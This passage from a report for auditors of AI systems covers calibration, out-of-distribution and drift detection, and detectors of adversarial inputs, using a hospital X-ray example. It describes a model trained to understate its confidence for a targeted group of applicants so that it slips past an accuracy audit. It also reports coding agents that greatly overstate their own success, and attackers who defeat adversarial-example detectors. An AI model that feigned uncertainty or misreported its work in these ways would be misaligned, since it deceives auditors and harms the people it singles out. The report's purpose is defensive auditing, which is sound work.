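On this task, five models trained for step-by-step reasoning had an average ECE of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for six ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed almost equally well, so the reasoning models were mainly better at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. The chat models also had instructions to reason step by step, but these evidently didn't close the gap. The two groups differ in more than their training, but there was also a large gap between two models from the same company, DeepSeek,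 whose reasoning model had an ECE of 3.1 points and whose chat model had 12.4.

Results for newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, using the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, did worst (0.367). GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, so raising the effort above standard did not improve its score.

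The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The comparison with people included only one volunteer. A good score also may not carry over to the same company's next version, since newer models in this test weren't always better.

Training can improve or worsen calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier research where training on human approval distorted models' internal probabilities, and other work where training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. The second finding is compatible with the good reasoning results above, because a model may state sensible probabilities for questions that have answers and still invent an answer to a question that has none.

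Training aimed directly at calibration works better. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training cut one model's ECE from 38.3 points to 4.9, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Models already seem to contain the information needed for calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that the model's stated confidence hardly follows. Steering the stated confidence towards that signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but this requires access to the model's internals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models are harder to train because their stated confidence figures start out bunched together, which leaves few alternatives to reward. The remedy is to teach the model to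 use a wider range of figures first.

All of this concerns questions with one short answer. A summary of a referral letter may contain ten statements, and if each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A single "95% sure" at the end could apply to each statement or to the whole summary. For long answers, an auditor should therefore ask for a figure per statement, or at least ask what the single figure covers.

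### Agents that predict their own success

Models do much worse at predicting whether they will complete a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks. They then asked a second copy of each model to inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

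| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Estimates made before any work began, with less information, had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models (0.53 to 0.64), but no difference was statistically significant. Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

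The researchers also corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a fitted curve, which reduced the ECE to 1 point. A curve of this kind keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58, and a programmer still has little idea which pieces of work to check, even though the ECE would look excellent in an audit report. The correction also depends on the mix of tasks. If it brings the average estimate down to 35% and the next batch of tasks is harder, with a success rate of 20%, the estimates will be about 15 points too high again.

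Asking for estimates during the task doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) used 499 programming tasks and found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as a task went on. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident, with its average estimate of success falling to 17% by three quarters of the way through. However, its estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks it completed and tasks it failed, so a rule that stops the agent when its confidence drops would also stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

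Training on the final outcome looks more promising. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that this training reduced the expected calibration error from 42 points to below 12 in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, without lowering the success rate. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and someone deciding whether to accept a particular attempt needs that distinction.

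### Do people decide better with the figure?

A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate is useful only if somebody makes better decisions with it. The clearest positive result comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered randomised trial with members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set, a list of answers that was shorter when the model's uncertainty was lower. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the top three answers, though they weren't always faster than people with no help.

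This is good evidence that the varying length of the list helps people. But the trial didn't compare the sets with what the hospital has, which is a single answer and a confidence figure, and the participants had no expertise to add. It is less clear how an expert should combine a set with what they already know. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is "underdefined", because the set doesn't specify how probable each answer in it is.

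Clinical studies are more mixed. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues showed experienced radiation oncologists a map of the uncertainty in outlines a model had drawn on prostate scans. The doctors worked faster and edited the low-uncertainty regions less, which leaves mistakes in place if the map is wrong. In a small breast-imaging study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists said that a certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heatmap of the image, had led them to revise their first decision. The heatmap alone didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Radiologists interviewed in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also wanted to see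 confidence levels, but that isn't evidence that the figures improve diagnosis.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to the hospital's fallback rule, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI system. About half saw all of the system's predictions. For the others, the system withheld predictions likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

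On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when shown the wrong prediction. Withholding the prediction recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians who worked alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. The abstention itself apparently influenced clinicians, some of whom may have taken it as a mild sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference.

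The experiment also tested the AI under easier conditions than it would face in practice, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would withhold more correct predictions and fail to withhold some incorrect ones.

Handing over uncertain cases lowers the error of the whole process only if the person does better on those particular cases. In the invented test of 1,000 X-rays from the previous section, the 80% threshold sends 100 images to the radiologist, of which the system got 29 wrong, and leaves 31 wrong labels among the other 900. If she misreads a share r of her 100, the total number of errors is

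31 + 100r.

At 5% this gives 36 errors instead of 60, at 20% it gives 51, and at 29% the handover doesn't reduce errors. The higher rates are plausible because images that are hard for the system may be hard for her too. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, found such an overlap. When wrong AI advice led examiners to change a decision for the worse, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable.

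Handing uncertain cases to radiologists is reasonable, but its benefit is largely unproven in clinical use. None of these studies measured a whole department's error before and after it introduced such a rule. An auditor can get part of this evidence by asking the hospital for the radiologists' error rate on the images they receive through the fallback, a figure usually missing from the vendor's calibration report.

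### Using uncertainty as a pretext

An operator may also have a reason to make a system look less confident than it should be. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Refusing them outright could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes the model report high uncertainty for them and sends them to a manual review slow enough that many give up.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can be trained to lower its confidence for a chosen group while still giving the same labels. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the manipulation and 91.8% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

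A calibration check can find it, because the model is right about these people far more often than its confidence implies, but the result depends on the metric. The overall ECE on the loan data rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 points, so the model would still have met a limit of 5. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.4 points in the confidence range to which the lender had pushed the group. Rabanser and colleagues therefore check every range separately. This would still miss the earlier bedside error, which cancelled out within one range.

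The lender could still cheat by giving the auditor false confidence figures. The researchers' system prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove cryptographically that it ran its actual model on the auditor's cases without revealing the model. Proving this took less than half a second per case on a laptop for the loan model. For a large image model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

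The method has several limits:

- The auditor's test cases must include enough of the targeted people. In the loan data they made up about 2% of the total, or some 22 people in 1,000, and the auditor doesn't know in advance whom to look for.
- A large gap isn't proof of intent. Models can be underconfident by accident, so a failed check is a reason to investigate further.
- A milder manipulation is harder to detect, though it also separates the targeted people less cleanly from everyone else.
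- The proof covers the model's figures and not what the operator does with them. A lender could leave the model alone and set a higher threshold for some applicants, or make the manual review unreasonably slow.

Passing the check also doesn't mean the outcome is fair. If the lender has little data on a group, the model's predictions for its members may have high uncertainty estimates and often be wrong. The model would then be well calibrated, but these people would still wait longer than everybody else. To detect this, an auditor has to compare how often each group goes to manual review, how long the review takes and how it ends.

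### What can an auditor say after a passed test?

An auditor can be fairly sure of a narrow statement such as "In January, on a random sample of this hospital's images, the installed version gave 250 bedside images a confidence between 80% and 90%, averaging 85%. It was right on 210 of them, or 84%, and the true share is probably between 79% and 88%." If the auditor could make similar statements for the other groups and ranges, the hospital could reasonably take the displayed figure roughly at face value for images of that kind.

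An auditor can write that the system "provides reliable uncertainty estimates" only after measuring how many errors the threshold catches. To claim that the fallback makes patients safer, the auditor also needs the radiologists' results on the cases they received.

The statement should name the conditions under which it stops applying, such as a new model version or a change in the inputs. For input changes, the auditor can set a limit in advance. For example, if bedside images exceed a fifth of the total, the hospital has to label a fresh sample and repeat the comparison. The auditor has to use judgement in setting the limit, because no benchmark can establish how much shift this particular system will tolerate. If the auditor has tested separate samples of bedside and ordinary images, the hospital can at least recalculate the average for a new mix, provided each kind of image has stayed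 the same.

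## How well can systems recognise inputs unlike their training data?

A calibration result covers only the kinds of image the auditor tested, so the hospital also needs to notice when an image of another kind arrives. Detectors recognise such images fairly well when they clearly differ from the training data, but much less well when they resemble it. If unfamiliar images are rare, even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false.

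### Why the definition is hard to apply

The Austrian catalogue defines an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability density p(x) is no higher than a small number ε. This definition works well for a single measurement. If age were the only input, the vendor could plot the ages of 10,000 adult patients and see that the density at age two is practically zero.

A chest X-ray may have a million pixels, so 10,000 training images cover almost none of the possible images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues cite research showing that even ordinary test images are practically never blends of training images. They conclude that only the training images themselves are unambiguously familiar. When they brightened test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the images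 became out-of-distribution.

Text poses a further problem because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts get lower values. A fixed threshold ε could therefore flag referral letters just for being long.

### Four families of detector

Developers therefore replace p(x) with a score they can calculate, and flag an input when the score crosses a threshold. Schweighofer and colleagues divide the methods into those based on classification, density, distance and reconstruction.

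Classification methods use the outputs of the model the hospital already has. The standard one is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence of the chosen label. A threshold of 70% flags the bedside image at 64% but not an image at 90%. However, softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of 12 and 9.8 give the same 90% confidence as scores of 2.2 and 0. An image with few of the patterns the network learned may have low raw scores for every label, so some methods use the largest raw score instead, which is 12 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

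Density methods fit a model of p(x), the probability density of the inputs. For example, the model can predict each pixel's brightness from the pixels before it and multiply the probabilities it gave to the actual values. If it predicts many pixels badly, the product is low and the method flags the image.

Distance methods compare features, the numbers that a network calculates just before its raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, its square is

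Σ (feature − average)² / variance.

Suppose two features average 0 in routine images, with variances of 1 and 100. An image with features 3 and 10 scores 9/1 + 100/100 = 10. An image with features 0 and 20 is further from the average in a straight line, but it scores 0/1 + 400/100 = 4 because the second feature varies widely in routine images. The detector calculates this score for each label and keeps the lowest.

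Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. A network trained only on adult chest X-rays should rebuild a toddler's badly. The score is the average squared error per pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, errors of 0.02 give a score of 0.0004, and errors of 0.1 give 0.01, which is 25 times as high. If the code is too long, the network may learn to copy any image, and the method would then fail to flag the toddler's X-ray.

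Density methods can fail even though they look closest to the formal definition. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) examined models fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. These models can assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures.

A biased coin helps explain this. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Nobody should expect to see 100 heads, though, because that is only one sequence and an enormous number have about 60 heads. Similarly, a smooth, plain picture can be highly probable pixel by pixel even though nothing like it occurs in the training data. A nearly blank X-ray from a faulty machine might therefore pass a density check. The 2018 paper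 concludes that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than the content of the pictures, but notes that other metrics and changes in training can make them work as detectors.

### Most alarms are false when unfamiliar images are rare

Researchers usually report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the hospital has to choose one, so the false alarm rate at 95% detection is closer to what it needs. To measure this rate, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, then counts the share of familiar images that it also flags.

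A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 95% that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs will also flag about 25% of familiar ones. Reducing these false alarms to 5% at the same detection rate requires an AUROC of about 99%.

Suppose the hospital replaces its earlier input check with a detector that good, and only 100 of its 10,000 monthly images are unfamiliar instead of 200. The detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. In general, with a share π of unfamiliar images, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

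πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The radiologists get about 20 flagged images a day, of which three are unfamiliar. They also get images under the 80% confidence rule, although the two groups will partly overlap. The hospital would have read the falsely flagged images eventually, so much of the harm is interruption. Sixteen or seventeen times a day, the radiologist on duty has to open an ordinary image ahead of others that may be urgent.

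If unfamiliar images were a tenth as common, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. With 100 unfamiliar images a month, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be real. So an auditor can't judge a detector from its detection and false alarm rates alone, and should also ask the hospital how many unfamiliar images it expects.

### What the benchmarks found

*OpenOOD* (2022) brought 35 methods into one benchmark and separated unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data (near-OOD) from those that are obviously different (far-OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to about 40 methods and to ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for four of these methods. ASH removes much of the activity in a late layer of the network before calculating the score. The nearest-neighbour method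 measures an input's distance to the closest training images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

ASH was the best of these four methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a vendor can't choose a detector based on someone else's results. On the bell-curve assumption, even ASH's 78.2% would mean that a detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs also flagged about 71% of familiar ones, or some 7,000 false alarms a month at the hospital.

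For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues put the test sets that detectors found hard in the near-OOD group, which partly explains the gap between near and far. For CIFAR-10 they sorted by content, and near-OOD pictures were still harder for all four methods. The benchmark leaves out detectors based on generative models, which had not yet worked at ImageNet's scale, so it provides little evidence about density and reconstruction methods. Its figures date from 2023 and come from everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a model pre-trained on a large unlabelled image collection, consistently helped detection, so current systems may do better.

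A more worrying result for the hospital is that detectors tended to treat harmlessly changed pictures of known objects as unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues added distorted and restyled pictures of the known classes, which a good classifier should still recognise. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near-OOD pictures in ImageNet, and the AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. In the hospital, a new machine with slightly different contrast could similarly set off alarms on images that the model classifies correctly.

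Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, offer an explanation for the misses. A classifier is trained to learn features that separate its own classes, not features that separate them from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

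To test whether a better distance measure could fix this, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet-scale tests. Even with examples of the unfamiliar pictures, which real detectors never have, the classifier couldn't separate the harder sets cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, but the result shows only that no linear rule separates the features. A more flexible rule might do better, though it would also need examples of the unfamiliar pictures.

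Softmax scores have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which label is right rather than how much an input differs from the training data. A classifier trained on adult X-rays can give a low-confidence label to a blurred adult X-ray and a high-confidence label to a toddler's. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles, larger models and extra training on unfamiliar examples don't remove this problem.

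Their argument is strongest for detectors built on the classifier alone. The hospital has other information, such as the patient's date of birth, and a rule that stops images of anyone under 18 doesn't depend on what the network has learned. For the toddler's X-ray, a simple check like this is probably better than any detector in the table. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a similar example of a system approved only for use in Germany. If driving outside Germany accounts for half of all unsuitable uses and a location check catches 99% of it, the check catches at least 49.5% of the total.

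### Can anyone learn to detect the unfamiliar?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what a detector can learn from familiar data alone in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They proved that this is impossible when all pairs are allowed.

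The hospital example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose the vendor's training images happen to include no patient with a pacemaker. Such patients may be a rare part of the application domain, or they may lie outside it. The training images are the same either way, so a detector built from them will treat pacemakers the same way in both cases and be wrong in one. The problem is worse if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, because the same image could come from either source. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap.

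Detectors can still be useful despite this result. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, and these can hold for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training images. This fits the benchmarks, where detectors did best on obviously different pictures. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every situation.

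Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They also consider a weaker goal, in which the detector eventually becomes good but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. Even this goal is impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, but it becomes achievable if a gap of known width τ separates them.

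The detector for that case accepts an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. No unfamiliar input can be that close, so the detector never accepts one, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the domain. If the domain also has a known maximum size, the vendor can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be impractically large. With a grid of ten steps per feature, the vendor needs 100 examples to fill every cell for two features and 10 billion for ten.

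Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that the weaker goal is achievable if the familiar data form a convex region, with no dents or holes, and have a continuous distribution. The detector can then accept any blend of training examples. This does not help with raw images, because new images are almost never blends of old ones, so the detector would flag nearly all of them.

The vendor can't confirm these assumptions from its own data, because they partly concern unfamiliar images that it doesn't have. If a vendor claims a mathematical guarantee of detection, the auditor should ask which assumption the guarantee depends on and why that assumption should hold for X-rays.

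### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

The hospital worries about unfamiliar images largely because the system may label them wrongly. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a detector by the errors it catches. They define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f is the model and Ω gives the correct answer. The ideal detector flags everything outside this set and nothing inside it.

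The two aims can differ greatly. Suppose the hospital's system is right on 94% of its 9,900 familiar images and 70% of its 100 unfamiliar ones. It makes 594 errors on the familiar images and 30 on the unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only those 30, less than 5% of all errors, and would also flag 70 correct labels.

Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 unfamiliar data sets with two kinds of network. They found that very good results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could give a false impression of safety and did not show which detector was best at catching the model's errors. They also found that detectors improved when developers left out training examples that the model got wrong. Other researchers have adopted the aim of catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts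 right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, treats OOD detection as a rough substitute for detecting errors.

The error standard is a good way to compare detectors, but an auditor should still test for unfamiliar inputs separately. If nine in ten toddlers' X-rays are routine, a model that labels them all "routine" is right 90% of the time. A detector that lets every one through scores fairly well on the error standard, although nobody has shown that the model can recognise an urgent condition in a child. Counting errors also requires correct labels, which the vendor has only for kinds of image that somebody has already collected.

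*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal representation of the situation and discarding a prediction if that representation lacks the meaningful features on which the output normally depends. Guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes this kind of monitoring from monitoring of the input or the output. The check could catch a confident answer that the model reached for the wrong reasons, even when the image looks ordinary. The developer first has to identify the right features, which may be much harder for disease than for a runway.

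### Detecting drift in a stream of images

A detector that examines one image at a time can miss a change in the mix of images, such as an increase in bedside images from a tenth of the total to a third.

To detect drift, the vendor compares a sample of recent images with a sample from the development period. Averages alone are a poor basis for this because very different data can have the same average and variance. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend using a neural network to encode each image as a short list of numbers, then applying a two-sample test, which estimates whether chance could explain the difference between the samples. One such test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, looks at one number in the code at a time and finds

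D = max |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of images with a value of t or less.

With 500 images in each sample, D must exceed about 0.086 to count as a change at the 5% level. If the code has 32 numbers, the vendor runs 32 tests, and the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 32 for each test, which raises the threshold for D to about 0.12. When bedside images rise from a tenth of the images to a third, a number that perfectly separates them from the rest gives a D of 0.23, so the test easily detects the change. If the number separates them only half as well, D is about 0.12 and the test will miss the change roughly half the time.

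With large samples, the test can instead flag harmless changes. With 10,000 images in each sample, the required gap is only about 0.027, so a rise in bedside images from 10% to 13% can set off the alarm even if the model reads both bedside and other images well. The Bonferroni correction also has to cover repeated tests over time, such as twelve monthly tests.

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers relate to each other. For instance, the shares of bedside images and of elderly patients might both stay the same while far more of the bedside images come from elderly patients. A kernel test can detect this because it compares whole codes, by measuring the similarity of pairs of images. To see how large a difference chance would produce, the vendor shuffles the old and new images together many times and recalculates the result each time. This takes a lot of computation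 with large samples, since 20,000 images form about 200 million pairs.

All these tests depend on the encoding. If the vendor takes the encoding from the urgent-or-routine classifier, that encoding may lack the information needed to distinguish a new kind of patient, for the reason Li and colleagues give. None of the tests can detect concept drift.

### Choosing the test images

A detector's measured performance depends largely on the test data. The draft standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025) would require organisations to document and justify how they chose and obtained their test data. Under the draft, if a system achieves robustness by handing control to an operator, the assessment can focus on how well the system detects out-of-distribution inputs.

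An auditor should start with images that could plausibly reach the system and cause harm. Photographs of cars are easy to detect, so the hospital learns almost nothing from testing with them. Images of toddlers or unusual implants, side views, and images from a new machine are better choices, and the list should come from radiographers and incident reports as well as from the vendor. The auditor also needs familiar images with harmless differences, such as slight blur, because a false alarm rate measured only on perfect images will be lower than the rate in actual use.

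The unfamiliar images should differ from the familiar ones only in the property being tested. If every toddler's image comes from a children's hospital, the detector may respond to that hospital's machine and fail on a toddler whose X-ray was taken on the usual one. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular test sets because processing had left obvious traces in the images, which made detection trivial. ISO/IEC describes "minimal pairs", in which a normal and an abnormal example differ only in the property under test. For X-rays, a pair could be images of the same patient from a fixed and a portable machine.

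The vendor must not tune the detector on the kinds of image that the auditor will use. In the OpenOOD tests, training on a collection of unfamiliar images helped mainly when the test images resembled that collection. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best revealed one unfamiliar data set, detection of that set improved but detection of others got worse. An auditor should therefore keep some scenarios secret until the vendor has fixed the threshold.

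Each scenario also needs enough images. To show at the 5% significance level that the detector catches more than 95% of toddlers' X-rays, the auditor needs at least 59 of them, and 59 are enough only if the detector flags every one. The result doesn't extend to pacemakers, because statistical inference applies only to the population that was randomly sampled, and nobody has a random sample of everything that might go wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* concludes that testers can measure a detector's false alarm rate, because representative familiar data exist, but not its absolute detection rate. An audit report should therefore give the result for each scenario and not claim that a detector "catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs".

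The hospital can partly overcome this limit once the system is running, because it can then sample from the population of images that actually arrive. It can review all the flagged images and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and estimate how many unsuitable images got through. This can take a long time, because missed images may be rare. If the detector catches 95 of 100 unfamiliar images a month, only 5 remain among some 9,400 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 will often contain none. The estimate would also apply only to the images that arrived in that period, and a new machine or a new group of patients could make it out of date.

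## How well can systems recognise malicious inputs?

Detectors stop most attacks of kinds their developers have already seen. Most published detectors for images have probably been much weaker than claimed when attackers design inputs to evade them. Such attacks take much more effort against the best-defended language models of 2025 and 2026, but nobody has shown that any of these models is safe from a determined attacker.

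Schweighofer and colleagues base certification on random sampling, which doesn't work for attacks because nobody can randomly sample the attacks that people will invent next year. An auditor therefore has to measure how hard a capable attacker must work to succeed.

Attacks on image classifiers usually alter pixels slightly, while attacks on language models use text. The text may be a prompt injection, like the hidden instruction in the referral letter, or a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get the model to produce forbidden content.

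### Detecting small changes to an image

Suppose someone alters the pixels of an X-ray so that the system labels a collapsed lung "routine" with 97% confidence. The 80% confidence threshold won't stop the image, and it may look ordinary to a radiologist. A detector has to find traces of the change in the image or in the network's internal values.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers. They cover the basic ideas well:

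- Three train a second neural network to tell altered images from natural ones. The developer attacks their own model and uses the results as training examples.
- Three use principal component analysis, which breaks images or internal values down into their main patterns of variation. An altered image may contain too much of a pattern that is nearly absent from natural ones.
- Two use other statistical tests to estimate how unusual an image would be among natural ones.
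- Two blur the image or add randomness and check whether the answer changes. If the 97% falls to 40% after slight blurring, the image is suspect, because a clear natural image should keep its label.

Carlini and Wagner tested each of ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that the detector exists, the second knows how the developer trained it but can't see its parameters, and the third knows everything about it. All ten failed once the attacker took them into account.

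One of the ten detectors had caught 98.5% of the pictures of handwritten digits altered by an attacker who didn't know about it. That figure was correct for one way of altering pictures, but an attacker who knows about the detector can look for another. Even against attackers who didn't know about them, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their developers had believed. On small colour photographs, the detectors that had done well on digits had to wrongly flag 40% of unaltered pictures to catch 70% of altered ones. At that rate, the hospital would get about 4,000 false alarms a month.

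### Why big gains in detection deserve suspicion

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a manipulated image is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than one might expect, given that a detector only has to refuse. In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance e for an image if it labels the original correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every altered version within e. An ordinary classifier can't refuse, so to be robust it must label every version within e correctly.

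Anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance e can use it to build a classifier that is robust at e/2. Suppose an attacker has changed the original image x into x′, which is at most e/2 away. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within e/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives to that image.

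The search always has something to find, because x itself is within e/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image x″ instead, but

distance(x, x″) ≤ distance(x, x′) + distance(x′, x″) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e,

so x″ is still close enough to x that the detector must label it correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender uses only the messages 000 and 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, but can correct only one.

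Running this classifier on an X-ray would be impossible in practice, because it would have to search 9 to the power of 1,000,000 images if each of a million pixels could move up to four brightness steps up or down. But it would need no more training data than the detector, and there is evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers. A very impressive detector would therefore imply a very impressive, if slow, classifier, and researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors.

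Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector reportedly handled 75% of pictures correctly at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier that is right on 75% at 1.45. The best classifier then known was right on only 30% at that distance. Weak testing is a much more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough, because most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attacker.

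An auditor can do the same calculation from a test report. The share of cases that a detector handles correctly is at least

1 − (labelling error + false alarm rate + share of attacks missed).

Suppose the hospital's vendor reports 6%, 5% and 4% for these, with attacks of up to 8/255. They add up to 15%, so the claim implies a classifier with at least 85% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. The best classifier for CIFAR-10's small photographs achieved about 79% at that distance when Tramèr wrote. X-rays may be easier or harder to classify, so the auditor should look for the best robust classifier on similar images. If the vendor's claim implies a far more accurate classifier than that, the claim could still be true, but the auditor should not accept it without an adaptive test.

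The reduction can also be checked against defences whose robustness is mathematically proven, so no attack can push their accuracy below the reported figures. One such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and one such classifier had 39% at 4/255, almost exactly what the reduction predicts. But the reduction requires a measure of distance that obeys the inequality above. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for stickers placed on an object does not. Nobody has a good measure of how far a hidden sentence changes a referral letter, so auditors can't apply the reduction to language models.

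### Classifiers that watch a conversation

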